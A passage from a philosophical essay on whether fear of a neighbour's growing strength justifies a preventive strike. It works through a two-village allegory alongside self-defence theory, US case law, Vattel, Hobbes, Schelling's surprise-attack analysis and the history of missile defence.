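Her principle does little to help the lower village against an honest builder. The upper village drills in the open and truthfully says that it fears bandits. It would still be fairly safe if it hung sixty painted wooden crossbows on the armoury wall to frighten them off. A bluff has the same effect on one's rights as the thing it imitates. If a builder keeps its rights when it becomes strong, it also keeps them when it only pretends to be strong, although it would lose them by pretending to be about to attack.

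On Jonathan Quong's theory, a person becomes liable by treating someone as though he lacked a right that he has. This also seems to clear the guards, since training to stop bandits does not treat the lower villagers as if they had no rights, whereas the raiders would be treating the guards that way. But Bolinger, in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, quotes a footnote in which Quong says that a person can also become liable by being responsible for other people's reasonable belief that he is going to violate somebody's rights. As worded, this requires no culpability, so it is broader than Ferzan's principle and might make the guards liable.

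Bolinger thinks philosophers tend to add such clauses without explaining them, so she compares two cases to find an explanation. In one, Alex follows Dahlia through dark streets and rushes at her in an alley, meaning only to scare her, and she stuns him with a taser. In the other, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin, and she tasers him when he comes to shake her hand. Both women are mistaken, but neither has been careless. Most people think the dignitary wrongs Alishan but Dahlia doesn't wrong Alex. Alex could easily have avoided creating the false impression, and Alishan could not. This matters more than the quality of the evidence, which can't explain the difference because the dignitary's evidence is excellent.

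Bolinger's own theory starts from how risk is distributed when everyone decides alone when to strike. People who care least about hurting the innocent strike soonest and are therefore safest, while careful people run the greatest risk. Mistaken force falls mostly on groups whom others already suspect. Bolinger argues that members of a community owe one another a fairer arrangement, in which a social norm marks certain acts as signals of aggression. Defenders must be able to recognise these signals at the time, and innocent people must be able to foresee which acts count as signals and avoid them. Someone who gives the signal anyway has no complaint against a defender who responds with force that seems necessary and proportionate.

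The villages might agree, for example, that nobody carries a weapon below the boundary stone after dark. A guard who did so on a dare would then be in Alex's position. But a fair norm could hardly treat all training as a signal of aggression, because the upper village could avoid sending that signal only by leaving itself open to the bandits. Guards who drill at noon on their own green are in a position much closer to Alishan's.

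### When showing a weapon counts as aggression

American criminal courts face a version of this problem when someone shows a gun, a quarrel turns violent, and the person with the gun claims to have killed in self-defence. Lee (2023) explains in *Strengthening the Law of Self-Defense After Bruen* that in almost every state, the *initial aggressor*, the person who starts a physical confrontation, cannot make that claim. This rule is the legal counterpart of McMahan's suggestion that people who look dangerous may lose the right to fight back. It does not settle whether the other person was entitled to attack, which generally depends on whether she honestly and reasonably believed that she faced imminent unlawful force and that her own force was necessary and proportionate.

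States define the initial aggressor differently. In some, the defendant must have provoked the attack to gain a pretext for violence. Others don't require such a plan but may require that he was doing something unlawful. In Connecticut, the initial aggressor is the person who first acts in a way that creates a reasonable belief that physical force is about to be used. Lee favours a broad definition that covers anyone whose words or acts created a reasonable apprehension of physical harm. She also thinks judges should generally let the jury decide whether a defendant was the initial aggressor if he pointed a gun at someone, or displayed it threateningly, outside his home.

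States also disagree about whether pointing a gun counts as deadly force. Alaska's statute classifies it as deadly force. New Jersey's excludes producing a weapon only to make someone fear that the person holding it will use it if necessary. Blocher, Buell and colleagues argue in *Pointing Guns* (2021) that criminal law doesn't give people clear enough rules about displaying guns.

The Kentucky Supreme Court split over a case of this kind in *Troy Dunkleberger v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2025). Dunkleberger and another man argued beside a campfire on a cabin holiday. According to one witness, Dunkleberger lifted his shirt to show the pistol in his waistband, then drew it and shot the man when he turned away to speak to two women on the porch. Dunkleberger said the man had pushed him, threatened to gut him and seemed to be reaching for a weapon. The trial judge told the jury it could consider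 whether Dunkleberger was the initial aggressor, and the jury convicted him of manslaughter.

The majority reversed the conviction. They held that a man who shows a lawfully carried gun without taking it from its holster has not used unlawful force, and so is not the initial aggressor. They accepted that showing a gun may frighten people, and thought that this was often the purpose. For example, a woman followed by a stranger may show him her holstered gun to scare him away. But they allowed that a man who shows a holstered gun and demands that someone come with him may be an aggressor. Kentucky courts already treated drawing and displaying a gun before a shooting as grounds for letting the jury decide that question. Two dissenting judges thought that lifting one's shirt to intimidate somebody could count as physical force, and that the jury should have judged the act in the context of the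 whole quarrel.

Drawing a gun does not necessarily make someone the aggressor if he had good reason to be afraid. The UNC School of Government's *State v. Stephens* (2020) summarises a North Carolina appeal in which a man brandished his gun after someone hit him with a piece of lumber. The court held that a jury could find he was entitled to brandish it.

The armoury resembles a holstered gun. If the guards lined up at the boundary stone with loaded crossbows and demanded that the lower village tear down its wall, they would resemble the man who shows his gun and makes a demand. The analogy is limited because the Kentucky majority relied heavily on constitutional rights to bear arms, which nobody in the valley has. Lee's definition does not support the lower village, even though the drilling makes it apprehensive, because she is writing about people who confront each other in person, and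 a neighbour who keeps a gun at home is not confronting anyone.

In *Defense of Person and Property*, Grotius quotes Livy's remark that men who guard against their own fears make themselves terrifying to others. He then quotes a Roman named Vibius, who asked someone carrying arms in the forum, "Who gave you permission to shew your fear in this manner?" Vibius saw the weapons as a sign of fear, but he assumed that a frightened man still owes the people around him an explanation.

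Both quotations come from a passage against killing out of fear, so they count more heavily against the raiders, who would be killing twenty people because they were afraid. Vibius, by contrast, asked the armed man a question. But the guards also bear some responsibility. Unlike the man in the forum, they have no magistrate who could give them permission, so the best they can do is explain themselves to the neighbours they have alarmed.

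### Asking for reasons and securities

In section 50 of *Of War*, Vattel asks whether we may attack a neighbour to prevent danger if, in a time of deep peace, it builds fortresses on the frontier, equips a fleet, enlarges its army and fills its magazines. He says the answer depends greatly on the neighbour's character, and that we should first ask for its reasons. If we have just grounds to suspect its sincerity, we may require *securities*, meaning guarantees that don't depend on its word. If it refuses them, Vattel takes the refusal as ample evidence of "sinister designs" and a sufficient reason to strike first.

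Vattel doesn't let the worried state demand securities from everyone. If a ruler has never shown signs of treachery, and especially if the two states have no current dispute, Vattel thinks the worried state should accept his word while taking sensible precautions. The upper village has always kept its promises, so under this rule the lower village may ask what the crossbows are for but must, for the moment, accept the answer.

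This part of the rule is lenient to newcomers who behave well, and Vattel sees the weakness in it. Even an honest neighbour may later quarrel with us unexpectedly, and if it has kept a large trained army while we have not, we will have only raw recruits. He concludes that its neighbours must keep large armies too, and laments the expense. Peace treaties once commonly required both sides to disband their troops, and he would prefer to revive that custom.

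The last step, from refusal to attack, is the most doubtful. How strongly a refusal suggests hostility depends on how often peaceful builders refuse. Suppose there are a thousand villages like the upper one, 100 hostile and 900 peaceful, and 90 of the hostile ones would refuse an inspection. If only 45 of the peaceful ones would refuse, then 90 of the 135 refusals come from hostile villages, and a refusal raises the chance that a village is hostile from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent. But if half the peaceful villages would refuse because they don't want bandits to learn how they defend the pass, there are 540 refusals, and the chance rises to only about 17 per cent.

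Vattel's confidence therefore makes sense only where peaceful builders have little reason to hide anything. A builder may also leave its strength unclear to deter a third party, as Iraq did when it stayed ambiguous about its weapons to deter Iran. An inquirer should at least ask why the builder refused and whether it would accept another guarantee.

Unlike strength, refusal is a choice about how to treat one's neighbours, so it can properly count against the elders. But on McMahan's account, refusal does not make a harmless village liable. It can at most give the lower village better evidence, and make the upper village more responsible if that evidence is misleading.

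### The walls of Athens

In the first book of his history (chapters 89 to 93), Thucydides tells how Athens finished its defensive wall by deceiving Sparta, a worried ally. The Persians had occupied Athens and left most of it in ruins, with only short stretches of its wall standing. After the Persian defeat in 479 BC, the Athenians came home and began to rebuild the city and its wall. Sparta sent envoys to ask them not to rebuild the wall. The Spartans preferred Athens to have no walls, and their allies urged them on because they were alarmed by the new Athenian fleet and the daring Athens had shown in the war.

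The envoys didn't mention this suspicion. They argued that if the Persians came back, they could use any fortified city north of the Peloponnese as a base, and proposed that Athens help pull down the walls that other cities outside the Peloponnese still had. Themistocles, who had led the Athenians in the war, advised them to promise to send their own envoys to discuss the matter, and they did. He left for Sparta at once but told the Athenians to hold back the other envoys until the wall was high enough to defend. Men, women and children worked on it, taking stone from any building that could supply it. The foundations were a jumble of unshaped blocks and gravestones.

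In Sparta, Themistocles put off his audience, saying he was waiting for his colleagues. When travellers reported that the wall was rising, he told the Spartans not to trust rumours and to send reliable men to look. He then sent a secret message telling the Athenians to detain those men, as quietly as possible, until he and his colleagues were safely home. Once the wall was high enough, he announced that Athens could now protect its people, and that it could judge for itself what was good for the city and its allies. The Spartans showed no anger, though Thucydides says they were secretly annoyed.

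It is hard to see how building this wall could have made the Athenians lose their right not to be attacked. Foreign troops had just wrecked their city, and Sparta had no right to keep it defenceless. Ferzan's principle doesn't apply either, because Ike makes a harmless act look dangerous and Themistocles did the opposite. Themistocles also had a reason to lie. Anyone who objects to a wall has a reason to act before it is finished, and if he had told the truth early, the Spartans could have done so while Athens was still open to attack.

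The deception still damaged Athens's credibility. Under Vattel's rule, a state may rely on its word until it has given others cause to doubt its sincerity. Athens had deceived an ally about its defences and detained that ally's inspectors. If the Spartans later asked about a new project, they would have good reason to demand more than a promise, and an honest Athenian answer would be less useful to both cities. Builders that expect to have the same neighbours for a long time therefore have a selfish reason to be truthful, unless the truth would get them attacked before they could defend themselves.

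### Must a builder reassure its neighbours?

The case for a duty to reassure rests on who created the fear and who can relieve it most easily. The upper village brought the crossbows into the valley, and only its people know why. If the elders could calm two hundred frightened people from the lower village by spending an afternoon showing them round the armoury, refusing would be callous. It would also expose the elders' own guards to a raid that the visit might prevent.

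Some assurances endanger the builder. If the elders show visitors how many guards watch the pass and when they change shifts, the bandits may hear of it. Visitors from the lower village would also learn where the twenty guards sleep, which a raiding party would need to know. A builder may also be weaker than it looks, and an honest count could end the fear that was keeping its enemies away. People who ask for transparency often overlook that it may lead to deaths when the builder is weak and has real enemies.

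A village can reassure its neighbour without revealing everything. Someone from the next valley, whom both villages trust, could count the weapons and report only whether there were more than were needed to defend the pass. The elders could store the crossbows up at the pass, a day's walk from the lower pastures, or put two locks on the armoury and give the lower village one of the keys, though this would be a bad idea if it delayed the guards when the bandits came. They could also invite people from the lower village to join the watch. Each of these offers is better evidence than a promise of peace. A village planning an attack would happily make such a promise, but it would be much less willing to keep its weapons where it couldn't quickly use them.

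The duty must also depend on whether the fear is reasonable. Bolinger describes a black man who hurries out of the rain into a motel lobby where a woman is using a cash machine. She knows that local robberies are statistically more likely to involve black men, and she tasers him when he takes out his wallet, which she mistakes for a gun. It would be perverse to tell him he should have done more to prove himself harmless. If frightened people could demand reassurance from anyone they feared, people who already suffer from prejudice would constantly have to provide it. The lower village's fear is different because it comes from a real change in what its neighbours can do.

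The most defensible duty is therefore limited. A builder that gives its neighbours reasonable grounds for fear owes them an honest explanation and any further guarantees that wouldn't seriously weaken its protection. How much weakening counts as serious depends partly on how much danger the neighbours face. If the guards could wipe out the lower village in a night, the elders should accept a good deal of inconvenience to make that harder, just as someone who keeps explosives at home should take more precautions than someone who keeps a kitchen knife.

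If the elders neglect this duty, the lower village has a legitimate grievance, but it may not kill the guards, many of whom may have had no say in the decision. Even the elders have only failed to relieve a fear, and killing them for that would be far out of proportion unless there was also good evidence that they meant to attack. The lower village may ask others to press for an inspection, or refuse to trade until the elders allow one.

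### Why an available assurance rules out a strike

If the upper village really is harmless, killing its guards averts no harm, so the raid fails the necessity condition whether or not anyone has asked for an assurance. But the lower village doesn't know the upper village is harmless. An assurance matters because it changes what the lower village can justifiably believe, and because some guarantees would protect it even if the elders were lying.

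Suppose the elders would agree to keep the crossbows at the pass under the eye of someone both villages trust. They would lose little by this if they are honest, and if they are secretly hostile, it would delay any attack and give the lower village warning. Either way, the lower village can reduce its danger without killing twenty people. Vattel reaches a similar result for states on the edge of war. In section 54, he says that one side loses its right to use force when its enemy offers fair terms, backed by securities if that enemy has broken his word before.

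An inspection can be an alternative to the raid even if the elders haven't offered one yet. American lawyers debate a similar question about people who use deadly force when they could safely have walked away. Most states don't require people to retreat from an attack in public. Lee objects that killing isn't necessary when the defender knew, or should have known, of a safe way out. The lower village has more reason to look for an alternative than most people under attack, because it is in no immediate danger. If it never asks for an inspection that the elders would have granted, it can't later claim that the raid was its last resort.

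Asking takes time, and the upper village grows stronger in the meantime. Suppose a week of talks raised the chance of a massacre from 10 to 11 per cent. With two hundred lives at stake, the delay would add two expected deaths, while the raid would certainly kill twenty people. Skipping the talks could be justified only if they were far more dangerous than that, as they might be if the request alerted a hostile council and led it to attack that night.

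An assurance given this autumn doesn't prove what the next council will do. The lower village can deal with some of that uncertainty by asking for inspections every spring, provided that a refusal or a sudden increase in weapons would warn it early enough to protect itself. As long as the inspections continue and would give that warning, fear of a future council doesn't make a raid necessary.

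## What if both sides are innocent and each fears the other will strike first?

Inspections take time to arrange, and frightened people may think they can't wait. Suppose the guards hear that some people in the lower village are talking about burning the armoury. Now the upper village is afraid too. Neither village wants a fight or has decided to start one, but each would strike if it were sure the other was about to. Each also knows this about the other, which gives it another reason to be afraid.

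### Hobbes on anticipation

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would all live in this kind of fear. He thought even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so strength makes nobody safe. The lower village has only hunting bows, but it could still kill twenty guards in their sleep. Hobbes thought this distrust, which he called "diffidence", makes *anticipation* the most reasonable form of protection, by which he meant subduing others by force or trickery until none is powerful enough to be a danger.

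Hobbes thinks some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires, while others would happily live within modest bounds. But he thinks the second group could not survive for long if they only defended themselves, so they too must be allowed to extend their power. Neither village contains would-be conquerors, but neither can be sure of this about the other. For Hobbes, a state of war lasts as long as people lack assurance of peace, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

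Anticipation in this sense would take far more than one night raid. After burning the armoury, the lower village would have to subdue the next valley, whose people would have heard about the raid, and then the valley beyond that. Hobbes also says that kings face one another like gladiators, weapons pointed and eyes fixed on each other, while their subjects keep working behind the forts. The kings' mutual fear doesn't lead to ruin, so there must be conditions in which a frightened party does better to wait.

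### The arithmetic of striking first

Those conditions depend partly on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that each village expects the following losses, in whatever unit it likes:

| | The other village waits | The other village strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This village waits** | 0 | 10 |
| **This village strikes** | 2 | 6 |

A village that attacks another that was going to wait loses 2, because some of its raiders will die and it will have made an enemy. A village attacked while asleep loses 10. If both attack, each loses 6, so when the other village is going to attack, attacking too is better than waiting. Jervis thought this advantage for the attacker made the security dilemma worse.

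If *p* is the chance that the other village strikes, the expected losses are:

waiting: 10*p*

striking: 2(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 2 + 4*p*

Striking is better when 10*p* is greater than 2 + 4*p*, or when *p* exceeds one third. At a 25 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss is 2.5 from waiting and 3 from striking, so a village that cares only about its own losses will wait.

Now suppose the upper village adds crossbows for use against the bandits, and the lower village would lose 14 instead of 10 if the upper village used them in a surprise attack. The lower village should now strike once 14*p* is greater than 2 + 4*p*, so its threshold falls to one fifth. At a 25 per cent chance of attack, its expected loss is 3.5 if it waits and still 3 if it strikes. The upper village has not acted wrongly or become any more likely to attack, but the lower village now has a selfish reason to attack it.

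### Whether fear feeds on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides, each with a temptation to strike too small to act on by itself, could end up attacking because each worried about the other's worries. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would like him to. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on.

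Schelling's analysis begins with some chance that each side will attack without good reason. *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), explains that governments can never reduce that chance to zero because they act on incomplete evidence and sometimes on false alarms, and because in a crisis the decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. In the next chapter, he assumes that both sides know how likely each is to make such a mistake.

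Schelling found that two sides who calculate will either both wait or both strike, without their fears gradually building up. If the chance of a mistaken attack is below both sides' thresholds for striking, both wait, and each can see that the other has no reason to strike. If the chance exceeds either side's threshold, that side strikes, and the other foresees this and strikes too.

Suppose each village has a 25 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. With the original losses, both thresholds are one third, so both try to keep the peace, but there is still about a 44 per cent chance that at least one will attack by mistake. When the new crossbows reduce the lower village's threshold to one fifth, it decides to strike. The upper village expects this and strikes too, because it would now lose 10 by waiting but only 6 by striking. War is then certain, although both villages would have preferred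 peace.

The householder and the burglar may also shoot because they are nervous, and in that case their fears do feed each other. If the householder's hand shakes, the burglar becomes more frightened and his hand shakes too, so each is more likely to fire. Schelling shows that something similar can happen between calm people who rely on imperfect warnings. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. If she expects an attack, it makes sense for her to demand less evidence before raising the alarm, but this makes a false alarm more likely. The other side is then in more danger of being attacked by mistake, so it has a reason to demand less evidence too.

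How far the danger rises depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each village has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a calm year, plus half the chance it thinks the other village will attack. Each village's chance then settles at 4 per cent. If each instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent, which is the lower village's threshold once the new crossbows arrive. If each adds all of the other's chance, both chances keep rising.

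Both villages would be safer if their watchmen were slower to raise the alarm. But neither village can check how long the other's watchmen would wait, and the bandits make waiting dangerous. Schelling compares this to two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. They would like to agree not to shoot so readily, but each may meet a real burglar. Arthur Lee Burns, whose work Schelling mentions, pointed out that a third party can also exploit such fears. The bandits might start a war between the villages by burning a barn and leaving no trace of who did it.

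### May either village strike?

A threshold shows when striking serves a village's own interests. It leaves out the people the strike would kill, so it can't show that anyone may kill them. There are four plausible views about what two innocent, frightened villages may do: both may strike, neither may strike, the village that created the danger must bear the harm, or a village may strike only if striking is the lesser evil.

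Hobbes supports the view that both may strike. He holds that without a common power there is no law, and without law nothing can be unjust. Everyone may do whatever he judges best for preserving his own life. Steinhoff calls this kind of freedom a liberty-right. A person has a liberty-right against someone to do a thing if he has no duty to that person not to do it. A claim-right is stronger, because it puts the other person under a duty not to interfere. On Hobbes's view, each village has a liberty-right to strike the other, but neither has a claim-right not to be struck.

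This view treats the villages equally by giving nobody a right against attack, so the guards have no such right to forfeit. But it would also permit starving bandits to burn the upper village's barns if they judged that they had to. Anyone who thinks the bandits wronged the village already believes that people have rights without a government. Even Hobbes doesn't advise the villages to attack whenever they feel afraid. His first law of nature is that everyone should seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it, and turn to war only when he has none. If the upper village would agree to an inspection, the lower village should ask for one by that rule. But if it attacked without asking, Hobbes would not say that it had wronged the guards, because he thinks people do an injustice only when they break an agreement.

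McMahan's account implies that neither village may strike if neither is in fact going to attack. Nobody is then responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, so everyone keeps the right not to be killed. If both villages obey this rule, they also get the only outcome in which nothing is lost. But a village may have to obey it even when waiting has the higher expected loss. If the chance of attack is even, the lower village's expected loss is 5 if it waits and 4 if it strikes. Under the rule, it must accept the extra loss because striking would kill people who have done nothing to threaten it. This is a hard demand, but the guards could fairly object that being killed to relieve another village's fear is worse.

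One possible answer is that the village that created the danger should bear the resulting harm. McMahan relies on this principle in the case of the would-be murderer. In a note to his earlier essay, he extends it to a man who makes a credible threat without justification but is bluffing. If the woman he threatens reasonably begins to fight, the bluffer may not fight back, unless perhaps her response is disproportionate. McMahan adds that if her response is wrong but excusable, the bluffer might be permitted to make her share the harm, though he should still bear more of it.

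But neither village is like the bluffer, and the bandits are more to blame for the fear than either village. Even if the upper village took the first step, the raids gave it a strong moral reason to do so, and McMahan's principle is much less convincing when applied to people whose actions were justified.

The principle is more useful for deciding who should pay for a remedy. Schelling describes two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, the upper village could pay for an alarm bell and a strong wall around the lower village. If these reduced the loss from a surprise attack from 14 back to 10, the lower village's threshold would return to one third. The upper village would bear the cost of reducing the fear it caused, without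 anyone being killed.

Finally, a village might claim that striking is the lesser evil even though the people it kills keep all their rights. Testing this claim requires counting the losses on both sides. With the original numbers, if the lower village strikes and the upper village waits, the lower loses 2 and the upper loses 10. If both strike, each loses 6. The valley therefore loses 12 whenever the lower village strikes. If the lower village waits, the valley loses 12 only if the upper village strikes, so the expected loss is 12*p*, where *p* is the chance of that strike. Waiting is better unless an attack is certain, in which case the two choices are equal. But a village that counted only its own losses would strike once *p* passed one third.

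The new crossbows make less difference than one might expect. With them, an attack on the lower village would lead it to lose 14 and the attackers 2, so the valley's expected loss from waiting is 16*p*. The loss from striking is still 12, so striking reduces the expected loss only if the chance of attack exceeds 75 per cent. Since the raiders would kill intentionally, a slight reduction wouldn't be enough to justify the strike. If the lower village would lose 100 in a surprise attack, the threshold would fall to about 12 per cent, before any margin for intentional killing. A lesser-evil justification is therefore possible in principle, but it requires a danger far greater than the harm done by the strike.

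### May the victims fight back?

If the lower village attacks after honestly and carefully weighing misleading evidence, its raiders are liable to defensive force on McMahan's view, because their attack is justified only on their evidence. The guards may therefore fight back, and their doing so does not entitle the raiders to kill more of them. Once the raiders see what is happening, they should run away. They are also liable on Steinhoff's view. Hobbes would also allow the guards to fight back, but for a different reason. He thinks nobody can give up the right to resist people who come to kill him.

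Strawser's account would seem to protect the careful raiders, and it seems unfair that people who were asleep in their beds should need some other justification for shooting the raiders. If the raid were the lesser evil, McMahan would say that the raiders were not liable, but given the numbers, a raid will rarely be the lesser evil.

If the raiders would be liable during the attack, they may also be liable before it. McMahan holds that a blameworthy intention to kill can be enough for liability. A careful raider may not be to blame, but she has still chosen to put innocent people at much greater risk. So planning the night raid could give the upper village a stronger case for a preventive strike than the lower village ever had. The guards would still have to use the least harmful means, such as sleeping somewhere else or sending word that they know about the plan.

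The hardest case is when both villages set out on the same night, each because it correctly expects the other to attack. Under McMahan's criterion, people are liable if they are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. If only the guards are liable, the lower village's archers threaten no wrongful harm, so they are not liable. But the same reasoning could equally start with the archers and show that only they are liable. The two sides can't have the same status under the criterion either. If neither side is liable, each is about to kill people who still have a right not to be killed, so both are liable. If both are liable, neither threatens wrongful harm, so neither is liable.

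Other facts will usually settle the matter. If the archers decided to attack while the guards were still hoping for peace, the archers threatened people who were not threatening them. If the two sides meet on the road and can still call out to each other and go home, killing is unnecessary, so neither side may do it. Hobbes's answer is most plausible when neither side decided first and it is too late to stop, because each side then has as good a claim to defend itself as the other.

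### What a rule permitting prevention would do

Each village also has to consider what its neighbours would expect if people generally accepted preventive attacks. This concern underlies what McMahan calls the most common objection to preventive war, and perhaps the most compelling. If preventing future aggression counts as a just cause, an aggressor can use it as a pretext for almost any war. States then have more reason to fear attacks presented as preventive and, since striking first brings an advantage, more reason to strike first themselves. McMahan cites a 2004 article by the philosopher David Luban and compares the objection to one that nuclear strategists make against weapons designed to destroy an enemy's weapons.

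This could happen in the village example. Suppose custom forbids preventive attacks, and each village thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will strike. With the original losses, each expects to lose 3 by waiting and 3.2 by striking, so both wait. If custom comes to permit such attacks and each now puts the chance at 40 per cent, each expects to lose 4 by waiting and 3.6 by striking, so both strike. Permission can also reduce the loss from striking. Part of the 2 that a village loses by striking a peaceful neighbour may come from other villages refusing to trade with it afterwards. If they stop refusing and that loss falls to 1, the expected loss from striking becomes 1 + 5*p* and the threshold drops from one third to one fifth. Each village would then strike even if it still put the chance of attack at 30 per cent.

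McMahan observes that citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just, so even states acting in good faith would regularly misapply a well-written rule. His example is the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003, which relied mainly on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, recent aggressive war and hostile language. Critics replied that the same things were true of the United States, but nobody in the administration would have accepted that this gave Iraq, Iran or North Korea a right to attack it. McMahan notes that the administration could reply that only unjust threats count, though he thinks the record of American interventions makes that hard to sustain.

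A supporter of preventive attack could answer that a strict ban is dangerous too, because it lets people who are planning a massacre prepare in safety. This is partly persuasive, and it favours a narrow permission over a broad one. If the rule allowed attacks on strong neighbours, everyone who might become strong would be afraid. Peaceful villages would have less to fear if it allowed attacks only on people who have planned a massacre, since they can choose not to plan one. But they would still have to trust their neighbours, or whatever institution authorised the attack, to read the evidence correctly.

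The objection is mainly about public rules. McMahan describes it as a practical concern rather than a matter of moral principle, and it doesn't show whether a particular person has lost a right. The patient in the earlier example is about to be paralysed, and his enemy plans to kill him. If he kills his enemy first and nobody else treats this as an example to follow, the objection doesn't apply to what he did. A legislature might still be right to forbid such killings, because most people who think they are in his position will be wrong.

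A particular attack can cause wider harm when it changes what others expect. States can rarely start a war in secret, and they usually defend it in public with reasons that other states can reuse. McMahan says that both a preventive war and the efforts to legitimise it may weaken respect for the principles that restrain war. The attacker must count these harms when judging proportionality. If people in the next valley heard about the night raid, they might start sleeping beside their weapons and shooting at strangers, and the lower village would be responsible for some of those deaths. These wider harms would matter much less if a raid were the only way to stop a massacre planned for the following week.

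An attack can therefore be wrong because of the example it sets, even if it doesn't wrong the people it kills. Elders who were plotting a massacre could hardly complain that killing them would encourage other villages to strike early, although the people of those villages could complain. McMahan also denies that people may be killed because it would be useful if everyone agreed to treat them as targets. A rule that permitted raids on armouries would not take away the guards' right to live, even if every village in the region had voted for it.

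## Can a purely defensive shield threaten others?

If neither village may strike, each can still make itself harder to hurt. But even a defence that seems harmless, such as a slate roof, can threaten a neighbour. Suppose the weaker lower village's only protection is its ability to creep up the hill at night and set fire to the upper village's thatch. If the upper village replaces that thatch with slate, it can attack without fearing retaliation. Nuclear strategists have worried about the same effect since the 1960s.

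### Nine interceptors

Suppose two hostile states each have 100 nuclear warheads, and one builds nine interceptors, each of which reliably stops one warhead. If the rival launches all of its warheads, 91 get through, which would ruin the defender almost as surely as 100 would.

Now suppose the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's warheads on the ground. One missile can carry many warheads, so if the rival keeps its 100 on ten missiles, the attacker has to destroy only nine missiles. The rival then fires its last ten warheads, the interceptors stop nine, and one gets through.

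| Warheads that get through | No shield | Nine interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first with all 100 | 100 | 91 |
| The rival retaliates with the ten it has left | 10 | 1 |

A shield that can stop nine warheads makes little difference to the people under it if an enemy attacks with 100. But if the shield's owner strikes first and leaves the enemy only ten warheads to fire back, stopping nine of them might persuade a reckless leader that he could survive a war he had started. *Defenses*, an article in the Texas Law Review, calls this protection a "quasi-immunity against retaliation" and treats defensive and offensive weapons in such cases as complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful.

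The rival can respond in several ways. To be sure that ten warheads would again get through after a first strike, it needs 19 to survive. If a first strike would still destroy nine tenths of its force, it must own 190, so it has a reason to build 90 more warheads in response to nine interceptors. If it then launches them all, 181 get through, and the shield's owner is much worse off than it was with no shield. The rival could instead keep its 100 warheads and plan to fire them as soon as its radars report an attack, but then a false alarm could start the war. It would be safer for everyone if the rival hid its warheads at sea. If 50 survived a first strike, the shield would make little difference, because 41 would still get through.

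The example assumes that the first strike goes well for the attacker. A leader who expected to destroy 90 warheads but destroyed only 80 would face 11 explosions instead of one, and even one could kill hundreds of thousands of people. In *Star Wars* (1986), a published discussion of American missile defence, John Pike argued that if both sides had leaky shields, whichever struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Lionel Abel could not see why equal shields would make power unequal. Equal shields can leave power equal and still make it much better to strike first. If each state has nine interceptors and enough spare warheads to use up the other's, the one that strikes first can expect a single warhead in reply, while the one that waits can expect to lose most of its force. Another participant, George Chapline, said he knew of no rigorous argument that a leaky shield on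 one side would have such an effect. The arithmetic gives a rival reason to worry, though it doesn't prove that any leader would strike first.

### From the 1972 treaty to Star Wars

The United States proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, and the Soviet Union refused. The two governments later signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), agreeing in its preamble that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. The US Department of State gave the same rationale in its analysis of the treaty.

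Under Article I of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, neither side could defend its whole territory. Each could put up to 100 interceptors around its capital and 100 around one field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol limited each side to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States chose silos in North Dakota but shut its system down within months because it was expensive and offered little protection. Neither side could base interceptors at sea, in the air or in space, and each could use its own satellites to check on the other.

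The example shows why silos are an exception. Interceptors around silos protect missiles from a first strike, so they preserve the power to retaliate. They do very little for a state that has already fired those missiles in an attack. Interceptors that cover cities help most when the enemy has few warheads left, as it might after being struck first. The same interceptor can therefore make a first strike more or less tempting, depending on what it guards.

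In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based defences that critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Its supporters had a serious moral argument that a country able to protect its people has less need to threaten anyone else's. Reagan called the reliance on retaliation "a sad commentary on the human condition", a phrase that Crisis Magazine's *The Moral Case for the Strategic Defense Initiative* quoted with approval. But in the same speech Reagan conceded, as Pike pointed out in 1986, that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

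Soviet leaders and American critics feared that pairing, and some enthusiasts gave them reason to. The Claremont Review of Books describes two advocates, Fossedal and Graham, who wanted layered defences and civil defence partly to restore America's superior power, an aim that goes well beyond protection. According to *Defenses*, it had become clear by 1987 that the system could not work in practice.

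President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, and the United States put interceptors in Alaska and California. Congress had already called for a limited defence in 1999, with Iran and North Korea in mind. Russia nevertheless treated the withdrawal as a threat. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, point out that Vladimir Putin presented the new nuclear delivery systems he announced in 2018 as a direct response. A leader's public reasons are weak evidence of his real ones, and Russia might have wanted the weapons anyway, but its response is the kind the example predicts.

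### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to stop missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China, with interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. Lamb and Grego note that the order also requires further work on ways to defeat an enemy's missiles before launch, which puts the first strike from the example in the same programme as the shield.

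A full attack by Russia or China would still overwhelm any system that the United States could build in the foreseeable future, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without demonstrating that it can stop even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Some experts therefore favour a smaller system for smaller attacks, such as an accidental launch, a North Korean strike or a "ragged retaliation". A ragged retaliation is the scattered reply of a force that has already lost most of its missiles, like the ten warheads in the example.

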